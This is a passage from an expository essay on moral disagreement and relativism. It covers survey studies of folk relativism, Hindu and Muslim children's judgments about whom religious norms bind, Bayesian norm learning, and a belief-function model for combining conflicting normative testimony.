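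Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that participants had been picturing people much like themselves. They asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about Dylan's stabbing and about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. A classmate thinks the act wrong, and someone else thinks it permissible. Each student was told that the second person was either another student at the college, a Mamilon from an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who cares nothing for love or friendship and wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated the statement that at least one of the two must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Ratings averaged 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A second study, of 151 students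 in Singapore, showed the same pattern, but the second speaker's identity accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 16% in New York.

These results are evidence about whether the claims are exclusionary, but not about whether the speakers disagree. Khoo and Knobe therefore asked some participants about error and others about disagreement. In the first and third experiments, the latter group was asked whether Jim could appropriately reject the other speaker's claim by saying "No". In the second experiment, they were asked whether the two speakers disagree. The third experiment added a factual dispute, in which an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter.

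| Experiment | Participants | Who contradicts Jim, and about what | At least one must be incorrect (mean, 1–7) | They disagree, or "No" is appropriate (mean, 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 248 | fellow student, stabbing | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | | Amazonian, stabbing | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | | extraterrestrial, stabbing | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 521 | fellow student, stabbing | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | | Amazonian, stabbing | 4.7 | 5.8 |
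| 2 | | extraterrestrial, stabbing | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 299 | extraterrestrial, stabbing | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | | extraterrestrial, Napoleon | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The further apart the speakers' cultures are, the less sure people are that one speaker must be incorrect, but they still say that the two disagree. Khoo and Knobe conclude that step 2 is false. They also argue that this counts against invariantism, which treats every moral disagreement as exclusionary and so conflicts with what competent English speakers say.

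The figures don't support quite so firm a conclusion. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments don't show that any single person thought both that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagree and that neither need be wrong. An average near the midpoint could come from people who are unsure, or from two groups with firm and opposite views. In the Napoleon case, one of the speakers has to be wrong about the helicopter, but participants' agreement with this averaged only 5.2, about the same as for two American students arguing over the stabbing. The drop to 3.7 is real, but it starts from about 5.2 rather than 7.

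### Were the two speakers judging the same act?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, found a more serious problem. Someone who reads that an Amazonian warrior approves of a stabbing may suppose that the warrior has misunderstood it, perhaps thinking that the victim was taking part in a ritual or had committed a crime. The warrior and the American would then be judging different acts, and both could be right even if relativism is false.

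They first repeated the original design with 615 people and got similar averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They also asked what participants had assumed. Agreement that the second speaker understood that the victim didn't want to be harmed was 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who assumed better understanding were more likely to say that someone must be mistaken, but the speaker's origin still made a difference when the researchers controlled for the assumptions they had measured in every version.

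They then rewrote the stories for 244 new participants. The child was now healthy, and the passer-by was innocent and stabbed "against their will". The second speaker thought that the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants chose one of three answers:

| Second speaker | Only the American is correct | Both are correct | There is no truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
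| American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Pentar | 53% | 28% | 19% |

The difference between the American and the Mamilon was no longer statistically significant. The Pentar remained an exception, but the researchers had described Pentars as feeling no pain, and participants may well have doubted that such a creature understands what is bad about a stabbing. A further study of 238 people tested this explanation. When the Pentar understood that humans dislike being stabbed because it hurts, 74% of participants said that only the American was correct if the Pentar could feel pain, and 70% said so if it couldn't. When the Pentar didn't understand this, 48% said so.

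So most people think that a foreigner is mistaken if he understands exactly what happened and still sees nothing wrong with it. But in the case of the Pentar that understood pain without feeling it, 23% said that both were correct, and step 2 needs an explanation of their answer too. All the acts in these studies were killings and stabbings. Sousa and colleagues argue that people treat harm as objectively wrong when they see it as an injustice. In their last study, 92% agreed that a Mamilon who suffocated a healthy child for its looks had done something "inherently wrong", whatever his culture's norms. Only 37% said so when the child was dying of a contagious disease. Few people would see eating pork as comparable to either act.

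### Do people take "wrong" to change its content?

Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, draws a stronger conclusion from the earlier surveys, that people treat moral words as context-sensitive, much like "I". He ran no new experiment, and first argues that most of the survey questions don't measure what their designers intended. Suppose two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on. Only one of them can be right, although the rule is a pure convention. So someone who says "only one can be right" about a moral question needn't believe in objective moral truth. The answer does show that the person takes the two claims to exclude each other, which is the subject of step 2.

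Read in this way, the survey answers vary a good deal. People are less inclined to say that one party must be wrong when their own society is divided on the issue, when they have just thought about how divided it is, and when they hold no strong opinion themselves. In a 2018 study by Jennifer Cole Wright, 85% of participants gave a mixture of answers across issues that included theft, adultery and selling children on the internet. Beebe compares theories of "wrong" against this variation. If the word referred to one standard for everyone, people should always say that someone is mistaken. If "stealing is wrong" meant "I disapprove of stealing", they should never say so. The variation fits the theory that the word takes its content from norms that the parties may or may not share.

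This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the participants what they thought the word referred to. Some of the variation also has a simpler explanation. Participants could answer that it is possible for both people to be correct, and someone with no firm opinion about euthanasia could choose this to mean that, for all he knows, either might be right. He would then be expressing his own uncertainty, which is compatible with there being only one correct view of euthanasia.

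People may also choose these answers partly because of how the answers make them look. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), propose that saying "each can be correct according to their own moral standards" is a way of showing tolerance. In their first two studies, with 210 and 200 people, participants rated a person who gave that answer as more tolerant, more empathic and better company than one who said that there is at most one correct answer. In a third study, 440 participants rated people who took a stand on particular issues. They thought better of the character of people who disagreed with them if those people were relativists, and of people who agreed with them if those people were not.

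A fourth study asked 352 people to answer in a way that would make a good impression on a listener. They gave more relativist answers when the listener disagreed with them than when the listener agreed. When the listener disagreed, 67% said that appearing tolerant would matter more for making a good impression than appearing committed, compared with 21% when the listener agreed. An American student who says that the Mamilon could be right may therefore be showing politeness towards the Mamilon rather than describing how the word "wrong" works.

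But when Moss and colleagues told participants in a fifth study that a future participant would evaluate their answers, it made no difference whether that person agreed or disagreed with them (1,094 people, p = 0.49). An anonymous stranger online may be too weak an audience, as the researchers suggest, or people may know how to look tolerant but not bother in a questionnaire. Khoo and Knobe's participants also readily accepted Jim interrupting somebody else's conversation to say "No", which is odd if they were anxious to seem tolerant. The signalling account is a reason to distrust small differences between surveys, but it doesn't yet explain the large ones.

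### Replies that deny step 2

Even if the surveys had settled what people think, a contextualist would still have to explain what Jim and Yör disagree about if both can be right. The oldest answer is that they disagree in attitude. The philosopher Charles Stevenson pointed out in 1937 that people can disagree because they want different things, as Cody and Sally do over coffee and beer. Similarly, Jim opposes stabbing strangers and Yör doesn't. Expressivists can explain the disagreement by this clash of attitudes alone, and a contextualist can accept that explanation while holding that each speaker also makes a claim about norms.

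But two people can differ in attitude without disagreeing. If one says "I like strawberries" and the other says "I don't", nobody would begin the second remark with "No". The dispute over the drink is different because Cody and Sally are deciding what to do together. An account of moral disagreement has to explain what makes a difference in attitude a disagreement when the people have no plans in common.

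In 2010, Gunnar Björnsson and Stephen Finlay offered a pragmatic account, which relies on what speakers do with a sentence as well as on what it means. According to Khoo and Knobe, they place the disagreement in the speakers' attitudes towards a shared content. Roughly, Jim and Yör could both accept that Dylan's act violates American norms, but Jim treats this as a reason to condemn Dylan and Yör refuses to. Yör's "No" rejects the condemnation, as Sally's rejected the suggestion that John had left some cookies. This fits with Jim not saying "by American norms". He talks as if the standard needed no mention, and Yör can object to that without denying any claim about American norms.

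Silk takes the common project to be the conversation itself, in which Jim asks Yör to accept norms that forbid the stabbing and Yör asks Jim to accept norms that don't. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell defended a closely related view in 2013, that the two are negotiating over how to use the word "wrong". Similarly, people who know what a chess champion does can still argue over whether she is an athlete. They are arguing about what should count as an athlete, and the answer may affect whether she gets a sports grant. The use of "wrong" matters a great deal, because people punish and shun others, and feel guilty themselves, for acts they call wrong. The obvious objection is that Jim thinks he is talking about a stabbing, not a word. Plunkett and Sundell's defenders can reply that people often negotiate without thinking of it as negotiation, but they are then attributing to speakers a purpose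 that many would disown.

Khoo and Knobe show how such a proposal can clash with another when neither claim is false. Suppose the vegetarian and the butcher are arguing and haven't settled which moral norms their conversation relies on. We can represent the conversation as a set of two contexts, S = {c₁, c₂}. The facts are the same in both, but the norms of c₁ forbid eating pork and the norms of c₂ don't.

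- "Eating pork is wrong" is true in S if the norms of every context in S forbid it, false if the norms of none do, and otherwise neither true nor false. Here it is neither.
- By asserting the sentence, the vegetarian proposes to drop every context in which it fails. That would leave {c₁}.
- By denying it, the butcher proposes to drop every context in which it holds. That would leave {c₂}.
- Two proposals are incompatible if no set of contexts, apart from the empty one, already satisfies both. None does here, so the two disagree.

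The model explains why each speaker can reject the other's remark even though neither remark is false. But according to the model, neither remark is true either, and each speaker would want theirs to be. If Khoo and Knobe's participants thought that both speakers could be correct, they also had in mind more than that neither remark was false.

Another odd consequence is that the vegetarian's sentence becomes true if the butcher gives in, because only c₁ then remains. She presumably thinks it was true all along and he has finally noticed. A contextualist can answer that nothing has changed for the pigs, only which norms the word refers to in that conversation. That may be right as semantics, but few people who try to persuade a butcher would describe success that way.

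### Replies that leave step 2 alone

Some contextualists can instead reject step 3 by holding that the context supplies the same norms for everyone in a conversation. Jim and Yör would then be talking about one standard, and at most one of them would be right. This reply is easy for the minority of contextualists who think that context selects among objective standards. For the others, it is hard to see which norms the context would supply when the speakers share so few.

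Truth relativists, for whom the truth of a moral claim depends on who assesses it, accept the conclusion and still hold that Jim and Yör contradict each other, since nobody judging by a single standard can count both as correct. Beebe objects that relativism predicts the wrong survey results. The American participants were assessing the claims, and American standards clearly condemn random stabbing, so the participants should have said that one speaker was wrong, wherever he came from. Many didn't in the original surveys, but most did in the redesigned ones, at least when the foreigner understood the act, so Beebe's objection now looks much weaker. The new results support invariantism equally well, though, so they don't give us a reason to prefer either view.

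The invariantist accepts all four steps. The best defence starts by showing that some apparent conflicts are not real. As with the five diners, one standard can give different verdicts in different circumstances, so if Yör has in mind a ritual with a willing participant, he and Jim may both be right about the acts they are judging. Other cases are about what somebody believes. One of Sousa and colleagues' participants explained, "According to the cultural values held by each person, the thoughts are correct," then added that whether the act is right is an entirely different matter. He was using "correct" in a detached way, as the Catholic uses "should".

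In the remaining cases, both speakers understand the act and mean what they say, and the invariantist says that one of them is mistaken. Khoo and Knobe reply that if this followed from the meaning of "wrong", people who know English would see it. They admit that this isn't decisive, because participants may be answering from a theory about morality that they picked up elsewhere, and such a theory can override what they would say in an actual quarrel.

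The invariantist still has to explain how Yör's word refers to the same standard as Jim's, and Moral Twin Earth shows that Boyd's kind of explanation fails. One alternative is that the word's practical role fixes its reference. Any word that people use to settle what to do would then refer to whatever really settles it, however badly they apply the word. This would explain both why the translator writes "should" and why the missionary and the islanders disagree. But it assumes that one thing really settles what to do, which a contextualist doubts. A more modest proposal combines naturalism about moral judgements with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. People on the two planets can then both be correct about what is "right" and still disagree about what to do.

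### Why "I should not eat pork" sounds milder

Suppose a Muslim woman and a Lutheran man are looking at a menu. If she says "Eating pork is wrong" and he replies "No, it isn't", they seem to disagree. If she instead says "I should not eat pork" and he replies "Well, I can", they don't seem to, and it wouldn't make sense for him to begin his reply with "No".

Part of the explanation is the word "I", which makes her sentence about her and his about him. We can test this by keeping the person fixed. Suppose her doctor prescribes capsules made with pork gelatine. She says she should not take them, and her cousin, who is also a Muslim, replies, "No, you may take those." They disagree about what Islamic law requires of her when she is ill. If her cardiologist says she may eat pork, he is not disagreeing with her, because he is talking about her heart.

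That last reply shows another difference between "should" and "wrong". People commonly use "should" for religious, medical and social norms, so a hearer will readily assume that the speaker means one of these. "Wrong" on its own usually suggests morality, and hearers tend to take it as the speaker's own view, as Soria-Ruiz and Franzén's experiments indicate. The Lutheran is therefore more likely to hear "Eating pork is wrong" than "I should not eat pork" as a judgement on what he is having for lunch.

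"Eating pork is wrong" also leaves out who is eating. It seems to cover everyone, but the speaker may not intend that. As Sousa and colleagues point out, some Jews may believe that eating pork is objectively wrong for Jews but not for Christians. If the Lutheran protests, a speaker with that view can end the quarrel by saying "I didn't mean for you". She would be clarifying whom the rule covers without conceding that it is merely her opinion.

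The vegetarian can't end the argument with the butcher in this way. She thinks the pig suffers the same injustice whoever eats it. If he asks whether she means that it is wrong for him too, she will say yes, and they will be in the same position as Jim and Yör.

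## Hindu and Muslim children judge who may eat beef

The vegetarian means her rule to apply to the butcher too, but many rules apply only to some people, and children have to learn whom each one covers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, which has a history of violence between Hindus and Muslims, a Hindu girl may learn that people must not eat beef and also know Muslims who eat it. She could conclude that they are doing wrong or that the rule doesn't apply to them.

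Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, asked 100 Indian children aged 9 to 15 about such cases. Of these, 63 were Hindus and Muslims from a school that takes both, and 37 were Hindus from a mostly Hindu school for low-income families in the city of Vadodara. The children heard short stories about Hindu and Muslim characters who broke a norm. Two of the norms were Hindu, including the ban on eating beef, and two were Muslim, including the duty to make a pilgrimage to Mecca when one has the chance. The stories also included a moral norm against hitting people.

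In one story, a Muslim boy named Masood eats beef at a restaurant. The interviewer asked children whether this was okay and why, how bad it was, and whether other Muslims would think it was okay. The last question matters because a child can report that Muslims allow beef, much as the Catholic expert reported Jewish rules, and still think Masood was wrong to eat it.

### What they said about Masood

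The figures below for religious norms were reported by the news site Quartz. The figure for hitting comes from *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds*, an announcement by Dahl's university, UC Santa Cruz.

| Who judged | What the character did | Said "not okay" |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu and Muslim children | A Hindu broke a Hindu norm | 67% |
| Hindu and Muslim children | A Hindu broke a Muslim norm | 9% |
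| Hindu children only | A Hindu broke a Hindu norm | 62% |
| Muslim children only | A Muslim broke a Muslim norm | 89% |
| Hindu and Muslim children | Somebody hit another person | 95% |

The answers about Muslim characters followed the same pattern. According to Dahl, almost no participants thought Muslim children should follow Hindu norms, while at least half thought they should follow Muslim ones. Most of the Hindu children said Muslims could eat beef.

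The researchers had thought the opposite result was quite possible. Hindus regard the cow as holy, so a Hindu child could easily conclude that nobody should kill or eat one. This reason, like the vegetarian's reason for sparing pigs, doesn't depend on who is eating. Yet most of the Hindu children didn't extend the rule to Masood, so someone who knows why a community has a rule can still be wrong about whom it covers.

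Hitting was different. Most children thought it would be wrong even if a god or the religious authorities permitted it.

Hindu children were less strict about Hindus who broke Hindu norms than Muslim children were about Muslims who broke Muslim norms. If 67% of all the children condemned the Hindu characters but only 62% of the Hindu children did, the Muslim children must have condemned them more often. Perhaps the Muslim children were stricter about anyone's religious duties, in which case the difference may not be due to loyalty or to the religions themselves.

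Younger children answered "not okay" more often than older children (56% vs. 45%). The older children may have been more lenient, or they may have applied each rule to fewer people.

The pupils at the mostly Hindu school had more Hindu than Muslim friends, spent more of their free time with Hindus and felt more warmly towards them. They too mostly expected Hindus to follow Hindu norms and Muslims to follow Muslim norms, so a child apparently doesn't need many Muslim friends to learn that the rule against eating beef doesn't apply to Muslims.

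### What "not okay" means here

When a Hindu girl says it is not okay for a Muslim to skip the pilgrimage, she may only be stating what Islam requires, as a detached speaker would. Or she may believe that people ought to follow their own religion. She would then be applying a single norm of her own to both Hindus and Muslims, and an invariantist could easily describe her judgement. Dahl's summary, that children think people should follow the norms of their own religion, fits the second reading better.

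Some later results also favour it. In *Crossing religious boundaries* (2022), adolescents and adults in India and the United States judged similar violations. The more religious the adults were, the more often they said that people were obliged to follow the norms of their own religion, whichever it was. If they had merely been reporting other people's rules, their own piety should have made little difference. Participants treated the obligation as fairly weak, though. When a religious norm conflicted with another concern, they favoured following the norm but accepted the person's right to break it.

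The same researchers also varied the setting. Participants often condemned a violation when the norm belonged to the religion of the place but not to the religion of the person who broke it. So a norm's scope can depend on where people are as well as on who they are. Fewer children would probably have excused Masood if he had eaten the beef in a Hindu temple.

A child may apply a rule to the right people without accepting it. In a later study, researchers interviewed 97 Hindu and Muslim children in India, aged 9 to 14, about eight religious, moral and conventional norms. The children's views on whether a norm should change depended on how good they thought it was, and their views on who could change it depended on who they thought had made it. A girl might therefore scold her brother for eating beef and still think Hindus would be better off without the rule.

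The researchers also sorted the answers statistically into four classes. One class contained 85% of the answers about conventional norms, and another contained 78% of those about moral norms. Hindu and Muslim norms were harder to tell apart, and 34% of the answers about Hindu norms fell into the class typical of Muslim ones. The children seem to have thought that the two religions had much the same kind of rules for different people.

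### Rola, a Druze woman who eats pork

Srinivasan and Dahl have since joined the Developing Belief Network, a consortium of psychologists that studies how children learn about religion. *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior* (Weisman, Ghossainy and colleagues, 2024) describes the network's first round of interviews, with children aged 4 to 10 from 39 cultural and religious groups in 17 countries. *Working across religions, cultures, settings, and development* (Williams-Gant, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) describes the second round, for ages 5 to 13. The network's members have interviewed more than 2,300 children, according to the John Templeton Foundation, which has funded the network.

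In most places the children judge norms of their own religion. In Lebanon, for example, Druze children, who belong to a small religious community, hear: "This is a woman named Rola. Rola is Druze. Rola eats pork." The interviewer asks whether that is okay and why, how good or bad it is, whether it would be okay if God said so, and finally whether it would be okay for Christine, a woman who isn't Druze. Maronite Christian children hear about a woman who doesn't fast before Easter, and Sunni children hear about one who eats food that isn't halal.

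Every child also judges someone who hits people for no reason and someone who breaks a convention. In the first round, the convention was that people don't wear socks on their hands. Several teams objected that socks make it hard to pick things up, so a child might condemn the act because it is harmful or impractical. In the second round, the character goes to work in pyjamas or a swimsuit.

Christine was a sensible choice for comparison because Christians generally eat pork. But if a Druze boy says that pork is not okay for Rola and okay for Christine, his answers don't show whether he thinks the rule covers only the Druze, the Druze and Muslims, or everyone except Christians. The order of the questions may also affect the answers, because a child who has just condemned Rola might take the question about Christine as a hint that the answer should change. Such a hint can't fully explain the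 answers, though, since the interviewer asks the questions about hitting in the same order.

Members of the network presented the first results on norms, from ongoing work, at a conference in Minneapolis. In *Children’s application of religious, moral, and conventional norms across cultures*, Yucel, Reyes-Jaquez and colleagues analysed answers from 1,253 children aged 4 to 12 in 21 cultural groups and 9 countries. The older the children were, the more they restricted religious norms to members of the religion, while they applied moral norms to everyone. The pattern held across cultures and religions.

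Older children also judged religious violations by people of their own faith more severely than younger ones did. If older children elsewhere become stricter with their own group, the drop with age in Gujarat, from 56% to 45%, more likely comes from older children applying the rules to fewer people than from general leniency.

### A moral rule need not cover everyone

The children applied the rule against hitting to everyone and the beef rule only to Hindus, which might suggest that moral rules are the ones that apply to everyone. Psychologists who follow Social Domain Theory include wide application in their test for a moral norm, and they hold that moral norms concern justice, welfare and rights for people of every religion. According to the rival Moral Foundations Theory, religious people count a wider range of norms as moral.

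Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, asked people directly instead of choosing a definition. They recruited 50 Jews, 50 Mormons, 50 Muslims, 55 Hindus and 50 secular people, and showed them 50 norms. Members of the four religions had supplied ten norms each, such as "Many Muslims believe they should only eat Halal meat". Participants first rated whether people in their own country should follow the norm, then whether that judgement was a moral judgement or some other kind. The researchers grouped norms with similar ratings on the second question and looked at which group had the highest ratings.

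For the secular participants, this moral group contained eight norms, all about harm, justice or rights. The Jewish participants' moral group contained the same eight, only one of which was a Jewish norm. Seven of the other Jewish norms formed a separate group, which suggests that Jewish participants saw them as special but not as moral norms. Mormons put seven of their own norms in the moral group, and Muslims put nine of their ten there. The Hindus' answers didn't clearly separate moral from non-moral norms. A second study with new participants gave the same main results.

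Social Domain Theory can't easily explain the results for Mormons and Muslims, and Moral Foundations Theory can't easily explain those for Jews. Levine and colleagues suggest that religions that seek converts may encourage members to see religious rules as moral. That is plausible, but they compared only four religions, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, over 90% of the Jewish, Mormon and secular participants in the first sample were native English speakers, compared with 66% of the Muslims and 36% of the Hindus.

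The results don't show that Mormons and Muslims think their rules bind everyone, because "moral" may mean only that the matter is serious. In every group, people were more likely to call a judgement moral when they had strong feelings about the norm. A Muslim could disagree that all Americans should eat halal meat and call that a moral judgement because he thinks it would be wrong to force the rule on others. Similarly, the Muslim children in Gujarat were very strict with Muslims who broke Muslim norms but didn't expect Hindus to follow them.

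### What five scoldings are worth

Researchers at Bar-Ilan University say a child has to work out which norms apply to her, which to others, which to everybody and which only in special circumstances. Adults explain some of this but rarely spell out a rule's scope, so she also has to learn from examples. The most useful examples are probably *sanctions*, responses such as scolding or exclusion that mark an act as a violation.

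*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed that learners rely on the *size principle*. If several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside the others, the smallest is the most probable, other things being equal. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains this with dice. A friend picks one of several dice, with between six and ten sides, and rolls it twelve times. Every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times more likely than the ten-sided one to produce that particular sequence.

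Nichols and colleagues first applied the principle to the difference between doing something and letting it happen. *Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, describes the experiments. Participants who saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome applied the rule to other ways of causing outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent them.

A single example was enough for this, possibly because people already expect rules to be narrow. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people learn this expectation, rather than being born with it, because most of the rules they have already learned are about what they do. Similarly, a child who has learned that several food rules each belong to one religion could reasonably expect a new food rule to belong to one too.

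Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, propose that children who restrict rules to one group may be drawing sensible conclusions from the evidence, whereas many psychologists attribute this to a tribal bias. If all the violations a child hears about involve one group, she need not be prejudiced to conclude that the rule is for that group. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) argued that studies of norm learning use an unsuitable standard for deciding whether children are biased.

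An invented example shows how strong such evidence can be. At a large street market, a girl sees many people eating pork, and a fifth of them are Muslims. She hears five people scolded for it, and all five are Muslims. She compares two rules:

- If pork is wrong for everyone, and anyone eating it is equally likely to get a scolding, each scolding has a 0.2 chance of falling on a Muslim. The chance that all five do is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032.
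- If pork is wrong only for Muslims, and people scold only those who break the rule, all five must be Muslims. The chance is 1.

The evidence favours the narrow rule by 1 to 0.00032, or 3,125 to 1. Even if the girl had started out thinking the wide rule was a hundred times more likely, she should now think the narrow one is about 31 times more likely.

The weak point is the assumption that under the wide rule anyone might be scolded. Suppose the scolders are all Muslims who believe that pork is wrong for everybody but consider it rude to correct strangers of another faith. Then the probability that all five people scolded are Muslim is 1 under the wide rule too, and the girl can't learn anything about scope from the scoldings. Even if she gives this only a one-in-ten chance under the wide rule, the probability of what she saw under that rule is about 0.1, and the odds fall from 3,125 to 1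 to about 10 to 1.

The figure also depends on the five scoldings being separate decisions. If one grandmother told off her five grandchildren at the same table, the girl has seen only one event, which gives evidence of about 5 to 1. And if only Muslims had been eating pork, both rules would predict equally well that all five people scolded were Muslim.

The size principle can also lead her to a rule that is too narrow. Suppose all five people scolded were children, but half of the Muslims eating pork were adults. By the same arithmetic, the principle favors "wrong for Muslim children" over "wrong for Muslims" by 2⁵, or 32, to 1. But adults scold children more readily than they scold each other, so the wider rule may well be correct.

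Children would get the best evidence of whom a norm applies to from scolding across religious lines. If a Hindu scolds a Muslim for eating pork but says nothing to the Christian beside him, a reluctance to correct outsiders can't explain the silence, because both are outsiders to the Hindu. Hindu children in Gujarat made this kind of judgement when they said that Muslims should follow Muslim norms. Hearing such remarks from Hindu classmates gives a child better evidence about the scope of Muslim norms than hearing Muslims scold one another.

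Hearing how common an act is can also influence children's beliefs about whether people should do it, as researchers found with 234 American children aged 6 to 9 in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*. A girl at the market, where most of the people eating pork are not Muslims, might therefore decide that pork is fine for everyone before she hears anyone scolded for eating it.

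### When everyone agrees

The size principle alone would leave a child with rules that are too narrow, because her examples always come from some particular group. If she has only heard Hindus scolded for hitting, she shouldn't conclude that Muslims may hit each other. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that agreement between people is evidence that a rule has wide scope, and report experiments in which participants treated it that way. The surveys of adults that Beebe reviewed also support this.

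May compares this reasoning to learning about the seasons. A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month and assumes this is true everywhere. Then she watches films in which people say that July is in summer. She can reconcile the two claims by supposing that each is true of a different hemisphere. Similarly, a Hindu girl who hears Hindus condemn eating beef and Muslims defend it can suppose that the rule against it applies only to Hindus. If she never hears anyone defend hitting, she has no reason to limit the rule against hitting in the same way.

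Agreement is poor evidence that a rule applies to everyone if a child has heard from only one group. A girl in an entirely Hindu village might hear everyone condemn both eating beef and hitting, and conclude that both rules apply to all people. The pupils at the mostly Hindu school didn't make this mistake, presumably because they knew something about Muslims even if few of their friends were Muslim.

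Disagreement is harder to interpret, because people also disagree when one side is mistaken. The vegetarian knows that most of her neighbours eat pork, but she doesn't conclude that eating it is wrong only for vegetarians. The girl therefore has to notice how the two sides treat each other. If the Hindus she knows avoid beef but don't mind Masood eating it, the rule probably applies only to Hindus. If they object to his meal, as the vegetarian objects to the butcher's, they think the rule applies to him too, and she has to decide whether they are right.

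## A visitor hears conflicting advice about shoes: a formal model of learning from statements

A newcomer also hears people state their rules outright, and the statements often conflict. In 2024, Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, computer scientists at Northwestern University, published a formal theory of how to combine them. The theory deals with *normative testimony*, which means statements that an act is required, forbidden or optional, taken as evidence of what the speaker or the speaker's group believes.

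In the example, a visitor goes to see his friend Mary, who has just moved to a remote island where the Flarps live. In the library, Mary whispers that he doesn't have to wear shoes in public, but he keeps them on. Later, in a coffee shop, he sees the boss scold a barista named Demarcus, who then yells at a customer, "put on your shoes!" Over the rest of the day, many other people tell the visitor that he can take off his shoes. By the evening he is quite certain that the Flarps don't require shoes, but he can't tell whether they forbid them or let each person choose.

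The theory concerns what the Flarps believe, whether or not they are right. In an earlier version, Olson and Forbus weighted speakers by how much the learner trusted them morally. That learner could not have discovered the norms of an immoral population, because it would have trusted hardly any of its members. A learner without that filter shouldn't simply adopt the norms it discovers. In a separate paper, Olson argues that machines that learn norms from testimony also need moral guardrails, because otherwise they behave ethically only if they are lucky enough to have ethical teachers.

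### Who said what, and where

Olson and Forbus represent a normative belief with four entries: the people who hold it, the behaviour, the context and the status. The status is required, forbidden or optional, and exactly one of these is correct. A piece of testimony has a single speaker instead of a group, and a fifth entry for the situation in which the speaker made the remark.

| | Who | Behaviour | Context | Status | Situation of the remark |
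|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's remark | Mary | wearing shoes | in public | not required | in the library |
| Demarcus's remark | Demarcus | wearing shoes | in public | required | just after a scolding from his boss |
| What the visitor wants to know | the Flarps | wearing shoes | in public | ? | |

Mary's remark is ambiguous, because "not required" covers both "optional" and "forbidden".

The learner needs a rule for combining such remarks into a belief of the whole group. Olson and Forbus start with five axioms that the rule should satisfy:

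1. Agreement counts. If Mary and Demarcus made the same claim, each would strengthen the other's, and since they disagree, the visitor should be less sure of both.
2. Order doesn't matter. The visitor should reach the same conclusion if he meets Demarcus before Mary.
3. Grouping doesn't matter. He can combine the remarks one at a time, or combine the afternoon's first and then add the morning's.
4. Going over the same remark again in his mind adds nothing.
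5. No speaker can silence another. Mary's word must not cancel Demarcus's completely.

The second and third axioms apply only after the visitor has interpreted each remark and judged its reliability. This is a major condition, because what a speaker means can depend on what somebody has just asked. Olson and Forbus conclude from the third axiom that systems trained in a single batch, such as language models, won't be good enough as social agents. This conclusion seems hasty, since people can also tell a language model new things in conversation after its training.

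### Why not ordinary probabilities?

People sometimes say things they don't believe, so the visitor can't simply count remarks. A remorseless meat-eater may say that eating animals is wrong only because he is with vegans. The model therefore assigns each remark a reliability between 0 and 1, the chance that the remark conveys what the speaker believes.

The visitor can't look into Mary's mind to find this number. Olson and Forbus suggest that he estimate it by asking himself how often he would say what he really thought in the same situation, first in a quiet library and then in front of an angry boss. They admit that an artificial agent has no such experience. The method can also mislead people, since a visitor from a country where staff openly contradict their managers would trust Demarcus too much.

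For a Bayesian calculation, the visitor would also have to estimate how likely it was, before he heard anything, that the Flarps required shoes, and how likely Mary was to speak as she did under each possible norm. Olson and Forbus think nobody can obtain such figures, because we can't observe beliefs as we observe rolls of dice. They prefer *belief functions*, a method Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, which needs only the reliabilities.

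Suppose the visitor gives Mary's remark a reliability of 0.9. If she is sincere, her remark supports "not required". If she isn't, it gives him no evidence. So he puts a weight of 0.9 on "not required" and the remaining 0.1 on the full set of three statuses, which means "I don't know". He doesn't have to divide the 0.9 between "optional" and "forbidden". In ordinary probability theory, he would have to give the 0.1 to "required", although nobody has offered him any evidence for that.

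That is convenient, but the argument against priors isn't decisive. A reliability is also an estimate about somebody's mind, and a visitor who has been to other islands could form a rough expectation about shoes.

### Combining Mary and Demarcus

The visitor gives Demarcus's remark a reliability of only 0.3, because of the boss. To combine the two remarks, he multiplies each weight from Mary's by each weight from Demarcus's:

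| | Mary: not required (0.9) | Mary: don't know (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Demarcus: required (0.3)** | contradiction, 0.27 | required, 0.03 |
| **Demarcus: don't know (0.7)** | not required, 0.63 | don't know, 0.07 |

The Flarps can't both require shoes and not require them. *Dempster's rule* discards the contradictory 0.27 and divides the other three numbers by what is left, 0.73, so that they add up to 1 again:

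- not required: 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.86
- required: 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.04
- don't know: 0.07 / 0.73 ≈ 0.10

If m₁ and m₂ are the weights from the two remarks, the combined weight on a set of statuses c is the sum of m₁(a)m₂(b) over all pairs of sets a and b whose overlap is exactly c, divided by 1 − K. K is the sum of the same products over all pairs that don't overlap.

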